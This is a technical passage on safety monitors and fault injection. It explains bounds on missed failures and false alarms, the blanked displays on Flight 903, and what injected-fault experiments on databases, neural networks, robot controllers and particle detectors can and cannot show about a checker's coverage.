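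Littlewood and Rushby advise against taking a monitor's properties from the primary's software requirements. Critical software usually meets its requirements, they argue, and the faults are often in the requirements themselves, so a monitor based on the same document would have the same faults. They recommend taking the properties from the safety case, the structured argument that the whole system is safe. On G-VATL, such a property might have concerned the distribution of fuel between the tanks. If the safety case is sound, the primary already satisfies these properties and the monitor is unnecessary. The monitor is there in case the argument is flawed, but it cannot protect against a hazard that the safety case never mentions.

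Some tools can automatically generate a monitor from a formal statement of such properties, along with a proof that the monitor will raise an alarm as soon as any of them is violated. This can make P very small but has no effect on *u*. Aviation guidance already suggests that designers can meet Level A, the most demanding level of assurance, by combining a Level C primary with a Level A monitor. Littlewood and Rushby offer their bound as a possible mathematical basis for such rules. To use it that way, assessors have to examine what a monitor checks as closely as they examine its code.

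### The price of false alarms

A monitor that raised an alarm all the time would never miss a failure, and one that never raised an alarm would never be wrong to do so. Littlewood and Rushby therefore give each monitor two probabilities of imperfection, P₁ for missed failures and P₂ for false alarms. The bound for false alarms is

rate of false alarms ≤ M₂ + F₂ × P₂

where F₂ is the rate of false alarms from a monitor that is imperfect in this respect, and M₂ is the rate of those caused by shared mechanisms. The primary's failure rate does not appear, since a false alarm can occur while the primary is working perfectly.

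As with a 1oo2 system, the risk is each rate multiplied by its cost, here the worst-case cost c₁ of an undetected failure and c₂ of a false alarm:

risk per hour ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F × P₁) + c₂ × (M₂ + F₂ × P₂)

A modest value of P₁, such as 10⁻³, already removes most of the risk from undetected failures. P₂ may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶ if false alarms have serious consequences. But if realistic tests produce no false alarms and support a value of about 10⁻³ for F₂, a P₂ of 10⁻³ may be enough.

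One consequence of the formula is that a monitor becomes harder to justify as the primary gets better. Suppose P₁, P₂ and F₂ are all 10⁻³, and leave aside shared mechanisms and any harm done when the monitor correctly shuts something down:

| Primary's failures per hour | Failures caught per hour | False alarms per hour | The monitor reduces risk if a false alarm does less than |
|---|---|---|---|
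| 10⁻⁵ | About 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10 times the harm of an undetected failure |
| 10⁻⁷ | About 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | One-tenth of the harm |
| 10⁻⁹ | About 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | One-thousandth of the harm |

The monitor is worth having with the least reliable primary, even if a false alarm is as bad as a missed failure. With the most reliable primary, it raises 1,000 false alarms for every failure it catches, so it is worth having only if the response to an alarm is almost harmless. A warning that sends pilots to a checklist may be harmless enough, but an automatic action that removes something they need may not be.

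### The blank displays on Flight 903

On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 flying from Boston to Miami, lost too much speed as it levelled off and stalled. The NTSB (1997) blamed the crew for letting the speed fall and using the wrong technique to recover. According to the Aviation Safety Network, the aircraft banked to 56 degrees, then pitched, yawed and rolled for about 34 seconds before the crew regained control at about 13,000 feet. One passenger was seriously injured.

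On this flight, a monitor treated a real roll rate as faulty data and blanked the pilots' main displays. According to an NTSB letter on the accident, the A300 shows airspeed, altitude and attitude on two electronic screens and navigation information on two more, and computers called symbol generators draw the images from sensor data. The monitor was supposed to detect failures of the data bus, the shared link that carries such data. It could not do this directly, so it looked for implausible values, such as a roll rate above 40 degrees per second.

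Littlewood and Rushby think that losing the displays at that moment put the recovery at risk, although the monitor did not cause the stall and the NTSB's statement of the probable cause does not mention the displays. The monitor did what its designers had specified, so P₂ in the bound could have been zero. Even a valid proof that the monitor's code was correct would not have prevented the screens from going blank.

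The problem was the link between the property and the event it stood for. Littlewood and Rushby call the strength of this link fidelity, and argue that engineers should measure it as a reliability because it varies from one demand to the next. An airliner in normal flight hardly ever rolls at 40 degrees per second, so a reading that high almost certainly means faulty data, but in a stall the reading may well be correct. The rule would therefore have looked excellent in records from thousands of uneventful flights.

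The false alarms from such a rule also tend to come when they do the most damage. Screens that go blank for a few moments are a nuisance in level cruise but a serious danger when the pilots are trying to recover from a stall. An analyst who multiplied the average rate of false alarms by their average harm would miss this connection, much as one who relied on average coverage would miss the link between hard demands and weak checking. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this mistake by using the worst-case harm.

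The designers could have raised the limit above 40 degrees per second, but the monitor would then have accepted more faulty data. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that a much better monitor was possible with the information available, and they conclude that this was probably the wrong place for one. They would have considered changing the surrounding system, for example by using a fault-tolerant data bus or adding checksums. A checksum is a short code calculated from a message. The receiver recalculates it to check whether the message changed on the way, so it can reveal corrupted data at any roll rate.

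## What can fault injection show about a checker?

In fault injection, engineers deliberately introduce faults into the primary and count how many of the resulting failures the checker catches. Otherwise they could wait years to see how the checker responds, because a good primary rarely fails. *An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors* (Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues, 2014) describes a test of this kind by Chandra and Chen on the PostgreSQL database. A faulty database should stop before it does damage. Injected faults broke this rule in 7% of cases, or 2% with the database's transaction mechanism, which undoes incomplete changes. These figures imply that the mechanism prevented about 71% of the violations.

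Most experiments follow the same steps:

1. Choose a workload, the set of demands on which the system will run.
2. Choose a fault load, the set of faults to inject, with their locations and timing.
3. Run the workload with the faults and count the runs in which the primary fails.
4. Calculate the share of those failures that the checker catches.

Fault injection gives an estimate of a checker's coverage, which is the share of the primary's failures that it catches. Many injected faults do nothing, and the calculation should leave them out. Lanzaro and colleagues found that a considerable number of the code changes they injected had no noticeable effect. Suppose 10,000 injections cause 3,000 failures and the checker catches 2,700 of them. Its coverage is 90%. The 300 failures it missed are 3% of the injections, so reporting only that 97% ended without an undetected failure would make the checker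 look much better than it is.

In Popov and Strigini's model, fault injection replaces the real primary with a population of altered versions, so the result depends on both the fault load and the workload.

### What a perfect score proves

Even if the checker catches all 3,000 failures, it may still miss others of the same kinds. If *m* is the probability that it misses a failure, the probability that it catches 3,000 in a row is (1 − *m*)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *m* is about 0.1%, so testers can be 95% confident that the checker misses no more than about 0.1% of such failures. With no misses, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of failures tested. A single miss among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

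The calculation assumes that the 3,000 failures are independent samples. If they came from 30 faults that each caused 100 similar failures, the checker might treat all 100 failures from a fault the same way. The experiment would then be closer to 30 samples than 3,000, and the limit would be about 9.5%.

Even with independent samples, the limit applies only to the mix of faults that the testers injected. Suppose 5% of the failures in real operation are of a kind they never injected, and the checker catches only a fifth of those. It then misses 4% of all real failures from this group. If it also misses up to 0.1% of the other 95%, the total rises to about 4.1%, about forty times the experiment's 0.1% limit. Injecting ten times as many faults of the same kinds would reduce the total only to about 4.0%.

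Popov and Strigini point out that a change in the fault load or workload could in principle move coverage to any value from 0 to 100%. They consider the extremes unlikely, but an assessor still needs a reason to believe the error is small. They quote Cukier, Powell and Arlat's warning that without knowing how probable the faults and activities are, "one cannot make any meaningful statement about the coverage factor of a system".

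### Radiation faults and design faults

Engineers can reproduce the natural mix of some faults, such as the bit flips that cosmic rays occasionally cause in a computer's memory or processor. They can expose the computer to much stronger radiation with the same mix of particles, spread over the hardware in the same way. Faults then occur more often, but Popov and Strigini see no reason why the checker should catch a different proportion of them. They expect the measured coverage to be accurate enough to predict behaviour in service, provided the workload is also realistic.

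Very intense radiation during testing might cause a second fault before the system has finished handling the first, which would rarely happen in service. Engineers can check for this by comparing the time between faults with the system's response time.

Nobody knows which design faults remain in a finished program, because developers would have corrected the ones they knew about. Testers therefore add an artificial fault to a program that already contains unknown real ones. The checker's chance of catching the artificial fault may be unrelated to its chance of catching the real ones.

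Many experiments lie between these extremes, because engineers know part of the natural mix and have to assume the rest.

### Weighting hardware faults in neural networks

A hardware fault can flip one bit in a number that a neural network stores as it calculates. The effect depends on the number as well as the bit, since flipping the same bit may barely change one number and make another enormous.

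Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, use this fact to estimate how often such faults change a network's answer. Their method divides the values in each layer of the network into ranges in which a given bit flip has a similar effect, and counts how often each range occurs when the network runs normally. It concentrates its injections on ranges that are common or hard to predict. It then combines the results:

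estimated failure rate = Σ W_k × p_k

Here W_k is the share of values that fall in range *k*, and p_k is the share of injections in that range that changed the network's answer.

Suppose 99% of values are in a range where a bit flip changes the answer 0.1% of the time, and the other 1% are in a range where it does so 50% of the time. Weighted by the share of values in each range, the failure rate is about 0.6%. An experimenter who injected equally into both ranges and forgot the weights would report 25%.

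For one small image-recognition network, Bires and colleagues compared TreeFI's estimates with the results of an exhaustive experiment of more than 9.4 million injections. TreeFI needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, and its average errors were within the target of one percentage point. An earlier statistical method needed 740,354 injections and more than seven hours. On a larger network, there was only time to test some layers with the earlier method, and its failure rates for those layers differed somewhat from TreeFI's. The two sets of estimates matched when Bires and colleagues applied TreeFI's weighting to the earlier method's results, so most of the disagreement had come from the weighting.

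This is strong evidence that the method correctly estimates the failure rate for single-bit flips on a particular set of images. Real hardware faults can change several bits at once, and Bires and colleagues deliberately do not assess how realistic the fault model is. The estimate's weights could also change if the network processed different images in service. TreeFI measures failures of the primary and includes no checker, but estimating a checker's coverage requires the same kind of weighting.

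### Ranking products by their response to injected faults

Dependability benchmarking uses fault injection to compare products that do the same job, such as databases. Testers expose each product to the same set of faults, which may include operator mistakes such as deleting a file, and rank the products by how well they tolerate those faults.

Popov and Strigini observe that researchers often distrust the exact percentages from such tests but trust the ranking. They argue that the ranking needs its own justification, because each product has different real faults. An invented example shows how it could go wrong:

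| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Injected failures caught | 95% | 85% |
| Real failures per million demands | 100 | 100 |
| Real failures caught | 40% | 90% |
| Undetected real failures per million demands | 60 | 10 |

Suppose the injected faults mostly cause crashes. Product A detects crashes very well, so its developers found and removed nearly all the faults that caused them. The remaining faults produce plausible but wrong results, which A's checks usually miss. Product B still has many faults that cause crashes, but it detects most of those crashes. The benchmark would favour A, although B has one-sixth as many undetected failures.

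A benchmark can also mislead when two products have the same coverage, because it does not measure how many faults each contained to begin with. Popov and Strigini conclude that the best product could have the worst set of artificially damaged copies.

### The case for representative software faults

Researchers have tried to solve this problem by studying real faults and injecting similar ones. Christmansson and Chillarege (1996) used records of faults in one release of a large IBM operating system to generate realistic errors for injection. Durães and Madeira (2006), in *Emulation of Software Faults*, found that a large percentage of real faults fall into well-defined classes. They developed G-SWFIT, a technique that imitates these faults by changing the program's machine code, so testers do not need the source code.

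*Field Studies on Resilience*, by Duraes, Fonseca and colleagues, summarises the field study behind this work, which covered 668 faults found after release in 12 open-source programs, including text editors, games and the Linux kernel. In 64.2% of cases the programmer had left something out, such as an "if" condition or a function call. In 33.1% the programmer had written something incorrectly, and only 2.7% involved unnecessary code.

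The team also sorted the faults into standard categories and compared the results with Christmansson and Chillarege's figures, after removing timing faults from the older study:

| Type of fault | 668 open-source faults | IBM study |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 40.1% | 43.4% |
| Checking of data or conditions | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| Assignment of values | 21.4% | 22.0% |
| Interface between components | 7.3% | 8.2% |
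| Missing or wrong function that needs a design change | 6.1% | 8.7% |

The two studies examined very different software, but most of their figures are close. Duraes and colleagues take this as a sign that the distribution is fairly typical of programs in general. That distribution gives testers a much better basis for choosing faults than guesswork.

There is also some evidence that code changes behave like real faults once the program runs. Lanzaro and colleagues cite an experiment in which Daran and Thévenod-Fosse compared 12 real faults with 24 artificial ones in a small safety-critical program and found that the errors from both groups spread in overlapping ways.

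Individual programs differ from these averages, however. Checking faults made up 44.9% of the faults in the text editor Joe, but 8.1% of those in ScummVM, which runs old adventure games. An assessor needs to know the distribution of faults in the particular system being assessed, which field studies of other programs cannot supply.

A fault of a common type can also be unrealistic because it is too easy to trigger. If a missing condition makes a program fail every time it starts, developers will find it long before release. In *Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software*, Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues (2010) used G-SWFIT to inject more than 40,000 faults into a database system and ran its test suite two million times. They concluded that 15% of the faults would not realistically have escaped testing.

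Three years later, a larger study, *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (Natella and Cotroneo, 2013), found a more serious problem. Natella and Cotroneo ran more than 3.8 million experiments on three systems and judged that up to 72% of the injected faults were unrepresentative of those left in finished software, because the regression tests consistently detected them. They proposed an automatic filter to remove such faults. Filtering makes the injected faults more realistic, but those that escape the tests may still cause different failures from those caused by the faults that remain in the real primary.

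Testers can inject errors directly instead of changing the code, for example by corrupting a value that one component passes to another or making a function return an error code. This is convenient because every injection has an effect. *Synergistic Simplex* used a similar shortcut when it replayed a car's actions from a clear road to imitate a missed obstacle.

Lanzaro and colleagues tested how realistic such errors are by changing the code of three widely used libraries and recording the errors that reached the programs using them. The faults corrupted much more data than the usual injected errors, which often alter a single bit or byte. When a faulty library returned an error code, it had almost always corrupted data in memory as well. A checker that handles a lone error code correctly might therefore fail when the data it relies on is also wrong. The faults in this study were also artificial,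 though their types came from field data.

The research makes a good case for choosing software faults carefully, but it does not establish that coverage measured with them is close to coverage in service. To show that, researchers would have to predict a system's coverage from injected faults and compare the prediction with the system's later failures. In 2010, Popov and Strigini called for more comparisons of this kind, because a method with wrong assumptions may still be accurate enough for some systems.

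### From an injected fault to a dangerous situation

An injected fault tests a safety mechanism only if it leads to a situation in which the mechanism has something to do. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAST*, measured how often this happens with learned robot controllers. They tested two controllers on six tasks in a simulator, such as passing a block from one robot arm to the other. They injected eight types of fault, including hidden objects, slippery surfaces, delayed arm movements and altered instructions, and used each type in 200 runs:

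| Stage | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The requested change took effect | 1,600 | 100% |
| The robot met the intended challenge | 1,230 | 76.9% |
| The robot violated a safety requirement | 699 | 43.7% |

In the 370 runs without the intended challenge, the robot failed at its task but broke no safety rule. For instance, a fault in the timing of a handover cannot cause danger if the robot drops the block beforehand. Counting those 370 runs as successes for a checker would credit it with handling situations it never faced.

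The team also repeated each run with an injection that changed nothing. None of these 1,600 control runs produced a false report of a safety violation. Exact repeats of the 1,600 faulty runs all gave matching results, so the violations were not due to random variation in the simulator.

The overall violation rate of 43.7% depends on how many runs the team gave each type of fault. All 200 runs with handover timing faults led to a violation, but these faults apply to only one of the six tasks. Without them, the rate would be 35.6%.

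A second experiment shows even more clearly how the fault load affects the results. Tian and colleagues tested the same controllers on the same tasks with several ways of choosing faults, each with a budget of 600 tests. Safety violations occurred in 35.3% of valid tests with EAST's own selection and in 41.3% with a simple rule that picked the first suitable fault. However, the simple rule covered only 12 of the 74 possible combinations of task, controller and fault type, while EAST generated tests for all 74 and obtained valid results for 63. With the simulator's standard random variations, the rate was zero because none of them produced a targeted challenge, so that result alone could wrongly suggest that the controllers were perfectly safe.

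Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. In 82 of the 182 violations that EAST's selection produced, the robot still completed its task. In one run, the team changed the instruction "place the container on the plate" to "place the plate on the container". The robot released an object in the wrong place, which broke a safety rule, and then completed the original task. If testers had counted only unfinished tasks as failures, they would have missed almost half of the dangerous runs, and a checker that stopped the robot in those runs would have seemed to raise false alarms.

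### What a detection rate measures

*ARGUS* (Benslama, 2026) applied fault injection directly to monitors. The ARGUS system watches the detectors in particle-physics experiments, which have thousands of channels that can go dead, become noisy or drift. One of its monitors uses fixed rules written by experts, and another uses machine learning to look for unusual combinations of measurements.

Benslama simulated a small detector and injected eight types of fault at various strengths, producing 2,720 faulty cases and 80 without faults. The fixed rules caught 33.2% of the faulty cases and the learned monitor caught 53.9%:

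| Fault | Cases | Fixed rules | Learned monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the size of pulses and in the calibration (gain shift) | 640 | 62% | 45% |
| Steady random noise | 400 | 57% | 94% |
| Bursts of noise | 320 | 59% | 88% |
| Extra pulses after the real ones | 320 | 0% | 30% |
| Pulses at the wrong time | 320 | 0% | 21% |
| Weaker light signals | 320 | 0% | 22% |
| Largest pulses cut off (saturation) | 240 | 0% | 56% |
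| Dead channel | 160 | 54% | 100% |

The totals depend on choices that have little to do with how often real detectors fail. Gain shifts make up almost a quarter of the cases because Benslama tested them at eight strengths and dead channels at only two. If each type of fault had equal weight, the fixed rules would score 29% and the learned monitor 57%. If gain shifts made up 80% of faults and the other types kept the same proportions relative to each other, the fixed rules would score about 54% and the learned monitor 47%.

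Many of the faults were also deliberately too subtle to detect, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a monitor is poor. In a separate demonstration, Benslama planted seven faulty channels in the simulated detector, and the same fixed rules flagged six. The seventh drifted too slowly to cross a limit during the test. Both results are correct, but neither gives the detection rate for a real detector.

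The zeros in the table are more informative than the totals. The fixed rules check only three quantities: the share of good pulses, the background noise and the calibration. Saturation changes none of them, so these rules will miss it however severe it becomes. This follows from how the monitor works, so it would hold for any detector with the same rules. Experts can write a rule for saturation and test it with the same injected faults.

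Neither monitor raised a false alarm in the 80 cases without faults. By the same statistics as before, either monitor could still raise false alarms on up to about 3.7% of healthy channels. Benslama states that the measured rates depend on the injected faults, and that no artificial test can put an upper limit on how many unforeseen failures a monitor will miss.

### What injection leaves out

Some causes of accidents do not appear in an ordinary injection experiment, however many faults the testers use.

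Wrong requirements are probably the most important faults that fault injection usually leaves out. Testers usually inject a fault by making the program depart from its specification, and Duraes and colleagues assumed that the requirements were correct when they classified real faults. But nearly all the serious faults in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft were in specifications, so changing lines of code would imitate the rarest kind of serious fault. If the checker's designers and the testers rely on the same mistaken requirement, the checker may accept dangerous behaviour and the testers will not count it as a failure.

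Fault injection can also miss failures caused by shared sensors. If testers corrupt only the primary's calculations, the checker still receives good data and has a fair chance of detecting the error. In service, a single bad sensor might cause errors in both. Testers can find out whether the two can fail together by corrupting the sensor data before it reaches either one. This test does not show how often the sensor will fail in that way, so engineers have to estimate that from other evidence.

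Testers usually count a failure as caught once the monitor raises an alarm. The backup fuel device on G-VATL might have passed such a test, even though the warning computer did not act on its signal. An experiment can also cover the response to the alarm if it continues until the system is safe, but a drill may make that response look more reliable than it is.

Faults that affect the checker need separate tests. Popov and Strigini's model assumes, for simplicity, that injection leaves the checker unchanged. Tests with the real checker exercise only those of its existing faults that the injected failures trigger. They don't show what happens if a hardware fault or a runaway program damages the primary and the checker together. To find that out, testers have to inject faults into the checker, its memory and whatever is meant to isolate it from the primary.

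Testing for false alarms requires another kind of experiment, with no faults in the primary. Testers need to include unusual situations in which the primary's data or behaviour is correct, such as a stall or a violent manoeuvre, because a rule like the A300 monitor's roll-rate limit may raise false alarms only in extreme conditions.

### Matching the claim to the experiment

*Fault Injection for Formal Testing of Fault Tolerance* (Avresky, Arlat and colleagues, 1996) distinguishes two aims of fault injection: to find and remove defects in a safety mechanism, and to predict how well the mechanism will work in operation. These aims call for injecting different faults.

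The team tested a fault-tolerance protocol that coordinated several copies of a program running on different computers. To find defects, they described the protocol as a tree of possible sequences of events and chose faults that would exercise different branches, trying to avoid many faults with the same effect. Other people had already formally verified the protocol, but the injected faults revealed two defects. The team found these defects without injecting faults in their natural proportions. To predict coverage, however, testers have to match those proportions or correct for the difference with weights.

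Popov and Strigini accept a third use of fault injection, as a minimum standard. An assessor can decide that any competent product should survive a certain set of faults and reject any that does not. Passing is a sign of careful design, and the assessor need not assume that the faults are typical.

| Choice of faults | What the results can support | What needs further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that exercise different parts of the checker | Debugging | Any failure rate or coverage figure |
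| A fixed set of faults with a pass mark | A minimum standard | A ranking of the products that pass |
| A random or correctly weighted sample of a known natural mix, such as radiation faults | A coverage figure with a confidence limit | Coverage of other causes, or with another primary or workload |
| Software faults modelled on field data | Debugging, a minimum standard, or coverage for those injected faults | Coverage of the primary's own faults |

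For readers to judge a coverage figure, a report on an experiment should state:

- the version of the primary, the workload, and how the testers chose and weighted the faults
- how many injections took effect, how many led to the intended situation, how many made the primary fail, and how many of those failures the checker caught
- what counted as a failure and what counted as a successful response
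- the results for each type of fault, including the number of different faults behind them
- the number of fault-free runs and false alarms
- whether the faults could affect shared sensors, the checker and the response to its alarms.

Popov and Strigini also ask researchers to explain where else their results should apply and how large the error might be. They find that many papers omit this explanation, though researchers often acknowledge that their results depend on the workload and fault load. Researchers can base the explanation on physics for radiation, and might use records of earlier versions for software if the failures in service resembled the injected ones. Without such an argument, the 0.1% limit in the earlier example describes only the 3,000 injected failures, and an assessor should not use it in a safety calculation as the checker's probability of missing a real failure.
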